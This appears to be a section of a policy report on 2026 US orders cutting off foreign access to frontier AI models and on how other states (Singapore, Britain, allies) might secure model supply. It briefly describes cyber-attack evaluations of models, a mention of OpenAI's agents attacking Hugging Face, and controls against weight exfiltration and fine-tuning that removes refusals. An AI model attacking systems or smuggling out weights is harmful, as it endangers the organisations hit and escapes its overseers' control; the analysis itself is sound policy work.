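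If that is accurate, acting before the evidence was complete could be reasonable. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) describes two ways to decide when a model needs controls. A government can ask whether the model gives an adversary anything it couldn't get elsewhere, or it can treat a dangerous capability as enough reason for controls, even if that capability is available elsewhere. Hoefer thinks critics underrate the second, because a government can't take back a capability after it has spread.

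This concern is more pressing for weights than for an API, because an API provider can cut off access at any time. But the provider can't take back an exploit that Fable has already written, and a single weekend of misuse might have been enough for a serious attack.

Anthropic disputes the danger. It says the government gave it only verbal evidence of a narrow technique, and that the flaws involved were minor and already known. When it later tested other models on the same tasks, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws. Every model tested on the exploit reproduced it, including the small and much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5.

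Anthropic ran these tests itself, but they are specific enough for others to repeat, and the government doesn't seem to have published a contrary result. If the results are right, foreign attackers lost very little when Fable became unavailable. Anthropic also says that Commerce's testers at CAISI found both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong.

The order may have had another motive. Hoefer mentions a report that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos and that officials feared the group would distil the model. That would explain why a rule about foreign military intelligence was chosen. However, the report had a single source, and Anthropic says officials never raised the subject with it.

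Some people suspected the order was revenge, because the administration had been quarreling with Anthropic over Pentagon contracts. Hegseth publicly celebrated the order, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict comparable models in the same way. But within two weeks OpenAI was also holding back a model at the government's request, so hostility to Anthropic can't be the whole explanation.

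Anthropic did not object to government control in principle. Days before the order, Amodei had written that the government should be able to block a model if outside assessment showed unacceptable risks. He also wanted protection against arbitrary decisions, which the government's letter did not provide because it gave no details of the danger.

### GPT-5.6 and the trusted partners

On 26 June, the day of the Mythos exemption, OpenAI began a restricted preview of GPT-5.6. In the announcement, which Mayer Brown quotes without naming the company, OpenAI said it had shown the model's capabilities to the government and, at the government's request, was starting with a "small group of trusted partners whose participation has been shared with the government." OpenAI called this a short-term step towards broader availability within weeks. Axios reported that OpenAI also said such reviews were not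 sustainable.

Press reports cited by HSF Kramer describe the first users as "approved organizations", which implies that officials decided customer by customer. OpenAI's wording is vaguer. The company may have needed approval for each customer, or it may have sent officials a list and heard no objection.

The administration denies running an approval system and says its reviews under Executive Order 14409 are voluntary. But OpenAI received its request in the same month that another developer lost two models because of a letter, and could hardly have ignored that example.

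One advantage of an informal request for the government is that it is harder to challenge in court than a letter like Anthropic's. Legion could sue over the letter because there was an official decision to challenge. A foreign customer left out of the GPT-5.6 preview would have had trouble finding such a decision, because on paper OpenAI had chosen to sell to somebody else first.

The government has since given "trusted partners" early access to other models. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* reports that membership may be one of the most sought-after privileges in corporate America, and that people outside the administration understand little about the programme. The annex to Lutnick's second letter was at least a definite list, although he could change it at any time.

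Informal approval can also continue after a formal licence requirement ends. The letter of 30 June ended the licence requirement for Mythos 5 everywhere. On the same day, Anthropic said it had restored Mythos to a set of American organisations and was still coordinating with the government about other partners, including those abroad. The foreign partners were still waiting for access, although no export rule blocked it.

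### Rules and bills up to December 2026

The Commerce Department has not issued a general rule on access to models. Its main new measure, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), covers rented computing. It took effect on 19 November and requires a licence when an overseas data centre provides large amounts of computing to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo.

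The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", roughly a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. At 16 bits, that is 7.5 × 10¹⁷ operations a second, or about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. At a tenth of that speed, the same fraction used for Venado in Section 3, a company could fine-tune a 100-billion-parameter model on a billion tokens in a little over two hours, but would need about 42 years to reach 10²⁶ operations. The rule therefore makes it hard to build a frontier model on rented chips, but a Chinese company with an open model's weights can still rent enough computing power to adapt it.

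The November rule also shows how awkwardly export law fits services. It attaches the licence requirement to chips sent abroad, and treats a change to a prohibited use as a new transfer of those chips. Even so, WilmerHale questions whether BIS has the authority for the whole rule. Serving a model to foreigners from a data centre in Virginia involves no exported chip, so the rule offers little support for another order like the one in June.

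The Remote Access Security Act had still not become law by mid-November. The Cloud Security Act, introduced on 26 June, would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse of rented chips by foreign adversaries, according to *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026). Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that congressional leaders agreed in early December to attach three other bills to the annual defence package. All three deal with China's access to chips or the equipment for making them. Of these measures, only the Remote Access Security Act could clearly settle whether access to a model is an export, depending on which technologies BIS chose to control.

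### Which training-adjacent work such an order stops

The June order did not distinguish between an official summarising a letter and an engineer producing training data. Its effect on a foreign government's model-building would depend on what that government had already received. The table assumes that the order names one commercial model and covers foreign governments.

| Work | What the order stops | What the government keeps |
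|---|---|---|
| Generating training examples | New examples from the named model | Examples it has already collected |
| Grading another model's answers | Further grading, even halfway through a training run | The partly trained model and the scores so far |
| Using agents to write training code | Agents that run on the named model | The code, which other agents can continue |
| Fine-tuning through an API | Use of the private variant, along with its base model | Its own examples and grading programs |
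| Running a copy on its own computers | New copies and updates | Probably the installed copy |
| Fine-tuning an open-weight model | Nothing | The weights and everything made with them |

The entry for installed copies is uncertain because it depends on the order's wording. The June letter required licences for exports and transfers, and a ministry that keeps running its copy isn't sending it anywhere. But a government that started using its copy for a newly prohibited purpose might need a licence, since American export rules can treat a change of use as a transfer. Washington would have trouble enforcing this on an isolated network, though it could withhold the next version.

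Collected examples would be less secure if Commerce treated some answers as controlled technology. A ministry's examples of legal drafting should be safe, but passing examples of software exploits to another country could count as a re-export.

The June order probably interrupted very little work related to model training. The two models had been available for three days, only a few partners had Mythos, and Fable already provided only limited help with frontier model development. Customers could go back to Opus 4.8 or use another company's model. An order that covered all of Anthropic's models, or OpenAI's and Google's as well, would leave a government with only the open-weight models it could run.

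Such an order also does little about distillation that has already happened. At the rate DeepSeek allegedly reached in July, a company could have made about 2.6 million exchanges in the three days before the shutdown. At 2,000 tokens per answer, that would be about 5 billion tokens, five times the amount in Section 3's larger fine-tuning example. There is no evidence that anyone did this with Fable in June.

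Nationality checks could make future orders cut off some foreign users sooner than others. A ministry would lose access at once because it would contract under its own name, while a company that buys accounts through American intermediaries might keep access until the provider found out. This didn't happen in June, because Anthropic cut off everybody.

Grading another model's answers is probably the work most exposed to a sudden cut-off. Training examples that a frontier model has already produced stay useful after access ends, but a half-finished reinforcement fine-tuning run needs fresh scores for every new attempt. A replacement grader may be stricter or reward different behavior, which would change what the model being trained learns partway through. A government could prepare cheaply by having a second model, ideally an open-weight one on its own computers, grade a sample of the answers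 from the start and comparing the two sets of scores.

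## Governments without a frontier developer at home

Few states have a frontier developer. The United States and China control about 90 per cent of the computing power used for frontier AI, and all fifty of the top-ranked models come from those two countries, according to an index by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, cited by Woodward and Rogoyski. Any other government can rent an American model, adapt an open-weight one, or pay for a national one. Britain is trying more than one of these.

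### What renting includes

OpenAI for Countries comes closest to what a government without a domestic frontier developer would want, since Stanford HAI says it allows local deployment and customisation. Customisation could mean fine-tuning, or only instructions in the national language. If OpenAI runs the data centre, local deployment puts the computers on the country's soil but doesn't give the government the weights.

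Plans for local hosting can also fall through for commercial reasons. OpenAI had committed to a data centre in north-east England as part of a £31 billion investment package from several American companies. It paused the project in April 2026 and gave British energy costs as one reason, according to Raconteur's *Locai Labs and Civo Sign Deal*.

Britain's autumn Budget included up to £200 million in model credits and access from OpenAI and Anthropic as part of a new biosecurity programme, according to techUK's *Budget Bytes*. Credits pay for use of the models but don't in themselves give Britain a right to fine-tune them, host them or keep them if the US government objects. In September, Britain also announced an AI partnership with the United States, which TechRadar's *The UK's AI strategy is missing one crucial piece* describes as a way to protect critical infrastructure, which is not the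 same as guaranteeing a supply of models.

Allied access to Mythos has been less steady. Singapore's government had no direct access in May. On 2 June Anthropic announced that it was widening access. RUSI says this was partly to make amends with European organisations. On 12 June the Commerce Department's order ended everyone's access to the newer Mythos 5. American organisations regained access first, and in September Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1 only to American organisations.

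None of these arrangements, as publicly described, guarantees continued access. An American developer could hardly give a credible guarantee, because an order from the US government overrides its contracts. It could promise notice or compensation, but neither would ensure access to the next model.

Spending more doesn't remove the problem. The United Arab Emirates has reportedly put about $148 billion into AI since early 2024 and has a framework with Washington for a five-gigawatt campus. Woodward and Rogoyski write that in return it accepted American export conditions and limits on its cooperation with China.

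### Was the June order aimed at allies?

Many Europeans thought so. Christakis's *The Anthropic episode* collects reactions from French politicians who agree on little else. Jordan Bardella, on the far right, urged support for the French developer Mistral. Jean-Luc Mélenchon, on the far left, spoke of "a digital colony of the U.S." A European Commission spokesman said the order showed why Europe needed more technological sovereignty. President Macron warned that European governments couldn't build on models that might be switched off overnight.

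The reaction spread beyond Europe and lasted into the autumn. The head of Upstage, a Korean developer, cited Anthropic's restrictions as the kind of risk that sovereign AI is meant to prevent (Thoughtworks, *Sovereign AI addresses the wrong dependency*). In October George Williamson, head of the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national AI institute, said that the country needs its own AI for the same reason (Stan, 2026, *UK can't rely on AI that could be switched off*). The British government's science advisers warned that the country could become little more than a high-value customer (Daws, 2026, *Council for Science and Technology urges UK AI sovereignty plan*).

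Christakis, a law professor at Grenoble, thinks the order distinguished between Americans and foreigners because export law does, not because it was a "kill switch" aimed at allies. In his view, the government was content for everyone to lose the models. He relies on reports that the administration first asked Anthropic to withdraw them voluntarily for everyone, Americans included. When the company didn't, officials had no ready legal power to stop Americans using an American model at home. Emergency economic powers require a threat that comes largely from abroad, and the Defense Production Act is better suited to demanding production than to forbidding it. Officials could use export law at once.

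This explanation is persuasive about the motive on 12 June, but it is harder to reconcile with how access was restored. Once officials could choose who got Mythos 5, they began with a list of American organisations, while allied defenders waited. This shows that allies come second when access is scarce, though it doesn't prove hostility towards them.

Washington's motive matters mostly because it determines which remedy would work. If the harm to allies was a side effect, published criteria and a duty to consult them might prevent a repeat, but if it was intended, only another supply of models would help. A ministry planning for the next interruption can't tell which case it will face. Christakis also argues that European banks and hospitals need such models to find their own software flaws before attackers do, contrary to politicians who say Europe is better off without them.

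### Singapore's model built on Qwen

Singapore has chosen to adapt existing models through its SEA-LION programme, which used to start from American open-weight models. The paper *SEA-LION* describes versions based on Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma. The later training of these versions used 16.8 million pairs of instructions and answers. In November 2025 the programme released a version based on Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, which has 32 billion parameters.

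Alibaba had pre-trained Qwen3-32B on 36 trillion tokens in 119 languages and dialects. The Singapore version was trained on another 100 billion tokens in Southeast Asian languages, according to TechNode's *Singapore’s national AI program drops Meta model and switches to Alibaba’s Qwen* (2025). Alibaba Cloud lists Burmese, Filipino, Indonesian, Malay, Tamil, Thai and Vietnamese among the languages this version covers. *Qwen-SEA-LION-v4-32B-IT*, AI Singapore's technical description of the model, describes the later training as instruction fine-tuning on a mixture of open-source and synthetic data, and model merging, which combines the weights of several trained variants into one. Synthetic data is text written by another model, so the training probably involved some distillation.

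China Daily (2025) reports that Alibaba supplied the base model and technical support for the later training, while AI Singapore curated the regional data, worked on optimisation and tested the results. It's unclear which of them ran the training on the 100 billion tokens. If Alibaba did, Singapore learned less about training than one might assume from the project's name.

The computing was cheap. The regional text came to less than 0.3 per cent of what Alibaba had already used. Section 1 gave about 76,000 processor-hours for an earlier SEA-LION model with 70 billion parameters and 200 billion tokens. Scaling that down in proportion to parameters and tokens gives

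76,000 × (32 × 100) / (70 × 200) ≈ 17,400 processor-hours,

or about $52,000 at an assumed $3 an hour. The whole national programme has a budget of S$70 million, which also pays for a second family of models, MERaLiON, as Tan (2025), in *Opening Remarks by SMS Tan Kiat How At SEA-LION Summit 2025*, explained. No separate figure for the Qwen version seems to be public. Most of the money presumably goes on people, data, testing and experiments, which renting processors doesn't replace.

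At its release, AI Singapore's model ranked first among open models with fewer than 200 billion parameters on a test of Southeast Asian languages, a good result for a model a sixth of that size. But AI Singapore ran the evaluation itself, and the ranking leaves out closed models, so it can't show whether a Singaporean ministry would get better Thai or Tamil by paying for access to Claude.

The model is easier to keep. Anyone can download it for free, and one version stores each weight in 4 bits, so it takes up about 16 gigabytes and fits on a single good graphics card.

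Singapore still depends on others for each new base model, though its move from Meta to Alibaba shows that it can change supplier. A later version of AI Singapore's model, *Qwen-SEA-LION-v4.5-27B-IT*, is again built on Alibaba's Qwen. If Alibaba stopped publishing weights, the programme would have to find another supplier or keep using an increasingly outdated model. Choosing a Chinese base model could also cause friction with the US government, which has since put Alibaba on its list of Chinese military companies.

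### How far open-weight models trail

The best open-weight models are much larger than Singapore's and have been catching up with closed models. AISI tested two of them, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, on hacking tasks in mid-2026 and found that the gap between open and closed models had shrunk during the year, according to Clark (2026) in *Import AI 465*. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which sells closed models, so he has no obvious reason to overstate the progress of open ones. Many estimates put the general lag at a few months, but RUSI notes that the data behind them is contested.

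The most detailed public comparison covers Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) used two tests. In ExploitBench, a model receives a known flaw in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome, and tries to turn it into a working attack. The other test, The Last Ones, simulates a company network of about 20 machines. An attack on it has 32 steps and would take a human expert around 20 hours.

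| Result | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Best closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | Significantly higher |
| Flaws turned into full control of the program | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached on the network | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Complete network attacks | Not given | 1 of 10 | 6 and 7 of 10 |

The zero for GLM-5.2 comes from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting any of this.

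The testers call the results preliminary. Kimi K3's overall score rests on ExploitBench alone, because the way the model was hosted limited which tests they could run. The American models ran with their system-level safeguards off, so ordinary customers would get less from them. The simulated network had no defenders and was deliberately built with a way in. With only ten attempts, one success is compatible with a true rate anywhere from under 1 per cent to about 45 per cent.

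Even so, the gap in writing exploits is too large to be an accident. This gap matters less for a government that wants to defend itself, since sorting alerts and reviewing code are easier than writing exploits. Hugging Face used open-weight models to help fend off an attack by OpenAI's agents in July.

Moonshot later released Kimi K3's weights under a custom licence, according to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. Few ministries could run the model on their existing hardware. Its 2.8 trillion parameters take up 2.8 terabytes at one byte each, and Moonshot recommends running it on at least 64 linked accelerators (specialised AI chips).

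Politics could also limit the supply of open-weight models. In July there were reports that the US government was considering restrictions on Chinese ones. A group writing for 179 founders and companies asked it to restrict dangerous uses instead of publication, and Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and others signed a joint statement defending open weights. Woodward and Rogoyski write that OpenAI and Anthropic were arguing the other side in Washington that week. An American rule wouldn't by itself stop a foreign ministry from running Kimi K3, but it could block access through the American websites and cloud services that most people use to get such models. Woodward and Rogoyski sensibly advise governments to keep their own copies of the weights.

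### Britain's plan for a model of its own

In June 2026 Cosine, a London start-up, announced that a group of large British institutions would help it design Lumen Sovereign, which it calls Britain's first sovereign frontier model. The Next Web's *Britain’s Cosine rallies BT, HSBC, and BAE* lists banks, telecoms companies and arms manufacturers among them. Tech.eu's *Cosine secures industry backing for Britain’s first sovereign frontier model* (2026) says the company's platform can run entirely on a customer's own computers. Cosine says it will build the model from scratch rather than starting from an open-weight model, using its own data from more than 30 kinds of regulated work, such as money-laundering investigations.

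The customers mainly want control. BAE Systems' *Why the UK needs its own ‘Frontier’ AI model* argues that Britain could tailor such a model to its own operations and change it quickly as threats change, without needing anyone else's permission. A fine-tuned open-weight model would offer most of that control. Building a model from scratch also lets the developer know what went into it, which may matter a good deal to a defence company that doesn't trust a Chinese base model.

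The resources look small for the ambition. Cosine had raised $8 million by June, and its partners had signed memoranda of understanding, which commit them to very little. The state is providing computing time on Isambard-AI, a supercomputer in Bristol that cost £225 million of public money, according to Mobile News' *Vodafone backs AI platform to keep government data off foreign systems*. NVIDIA's *How the UK Is Turning Sovereign AI Ambition Into Action* says the machine runs on 5,400 American chips.

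Woodward and Rogoyski put Britain's public AI computing at 21 exaflops, or 2.1 × 10¹⁹ operations a second, most of it at Isambard-AI. At a tenth of that speed, as assumed for Venado in Section 3, pre-training a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model would take roughly five weeks, and a run of 10²⁶ operations would take roughly a year and a half. Cosine has to share Isambard-AI with others, but it could plausibly train a model of Llama 3's class in the time available. That would not be a frontier model in 2026.

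Records from 30 kinds of regulated work are also unlikely to come close to the 15 trillion tokens that Meta used, so Cosine probably needs either a lot of general text as well or a much smaller model.

Cosine was aiming to deploy the model by the end of 2026. In late October, techUK's *Sovereign AI for Central Government*, written by one of the partners, still described it as under development. The University of Bristol's *UK Sovereign AI* calls it a "frontier coding model", which is a narrower and more achievable goal. A model that writes good code in the old languages of British banking and defence systems could be well worth having even if it didn't compete with GPT-6 Astra at anything else.

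Two other British companies, Locai Labs and Civo, plan a series of models with up to about 256 billion parameters. They also signed a memorandum.

### What a state can control, and at what price

Woodward and Rogoyski argue that a state should choose which parts of sovereignty to buy instead of treating it as a single thing. Their indicative costs are as follows.

| What the state controls | What it pays for | Cost |
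|---|---|---|
| Running models | Its own computers, with open-weight or licensed models | Tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars |
| Data and legal authority | Control of the data, and power to audit systems | Modest, mostly legal work |
| National models | Fine-tuning for its languages and priorities | Under $10 million per model |
| Testing and skills | Independent tests, and people to run and adapt models | Tens of millions of dollars a year |

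A cluster of 100,000 chips, the usual unit for frontier training in 2026, costs an estimated $3 billion to $5 billion. It needs 130 to 180 megawatts of power, while Isambard-AI draws about 5. A one-gigawatt data centre costs nearly $40 billion.

The paper is a draft that hasn't been peer reviewed, and some of these figures come from a consultancy and from blogs. The cheaper items can be checked roughly against the others. At $3 billion to $5 billion for 100,000 chips, each chip costs $30,000 to $50,000 including supporting infrastructure, so the 64 that Kimi K3 needs would cost around $2 million to $3 million. A small buyer would pay more per chip, but $100 million should still buy at least twenty such installations, which makes the first row of the table believable. Singapore's computing costs fit easily within the third row.

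Their case against building rests on a moving target. They cite evidence that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability halves about every eight months, so a determined state can always build an older model. How old depends on its budget. Suppose the leaders spend $1 billion on a training run and a state can spend $50 million, a twentieth as much. It has to wait until the cost has fallen twentyfold, which takes

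8 × log₂ 20 ≈ 35 months.

Cheaper chips would shorten the wait, and a lack of experienced staff would lengthen it. On these numbers, the state's own model would be nearly three years behind the frontier, while Kimi K3 appears to be much closer. If capability is the only concern, a state with $50 million should download a model and adapt it.

However, Thomson Reuters recently said that it had developed a model for $40 million, with help from Imperial College London, that rivals the big models, according to Silverman in *Imperial and Thomson Reuters pioneer technical approach*. The claim comes from the organisations that made the model. The model may be strongest on legal and accounting work, because Thomson Reuters sells services to lawyers and accountants. If independent tests on other work confirmed the result, Woodward and Rogoyski's cost argument would be much weaker.

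Europe built its own satellite navigation system, Galileo, because it didn't fully trust American promises to keep GPS available, even after decades of alliance. Galileo is an imperfect precedent for building a frontier model. A navigation system stays useful for many years, so paying for Galileo largely solved Europe's problem, whereas a frontier model is out of date within a year and the next one costs much more.

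They therefore recommend that a state rent models from at least two suppliers, preferably in different countries, keep an open-weight model on its own computers, and regularly practise switching to it. This prepares the state well for a sudden loss of access, but they concede that a model which trails the frontier is "a floor, not parity", so the state would have weaker tools until access returned. A US directive of June 2026 similarly tells the country's security agencies to adapt commercial or open models from several suppliers.

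### Bargaining and sharing among allies

To make rented access more secure, Woodward and Rogoyski want allies to negotiate standing assurances with Washington, with published criteria for restrictions, advance consultation and exemptions for allied users. IPPR, a British think tank, doubts in *Public sector worryingly dependent on US tech* that Britain could get much alone, because its strengths in chip design and AI applications give it little to bargain with. It proposes an alliance of middle powers, and the former minister Darren Jones suggests France, Germany, Japan and South Korea as partners.

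The Netherlands might matter more than any of them, because the Dutch company ASML leads the world in the lithography machines that make advanced chips. The US government would take a threat to withhold those machines seriously. But carrying out the threat would be expensive and would invite retaliation, so an alliance would probably use it only to ask for better terms.

Allies could also ask to share one copy of a closed model. An operator licensed by the developer and the allied governments would hold the weights in an allied country and run the model for all of those governments. The repealed AI Diffusion Rule, described in Section 8, would have allowed something similar.

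The operator could monitor fine-tuning by running every job itself. It would record who requested the training and how much data they used, and would test whether each adapter made the model comply with requests it previously refused before deploying it. Members might not want to give secret material to a shared operator, so this arrangement would suit language and legal work better than intelligence work.

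Copying the weights would be fairly easy to prevent, because they are so much larger than the model's answers. A hundred continuous streams of text, each at 100 tokens a second and about four bytes per token, produce roughly 3.5 gigabytes a day. If the operator capped outgoing data at that amount, a thief would need about 290 days to smuggle out a one-terabyte model, even using the entire allowance. The cap would not prevent distillation, so the operator would also have to monitor requests, as Anthropic does.

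The harder problem is deciding who could turn the shared copy off. The US government would be reluctant to license a copy it couldn't shut down, but if it kept that power, the allies would be in about the same position as they were in June.
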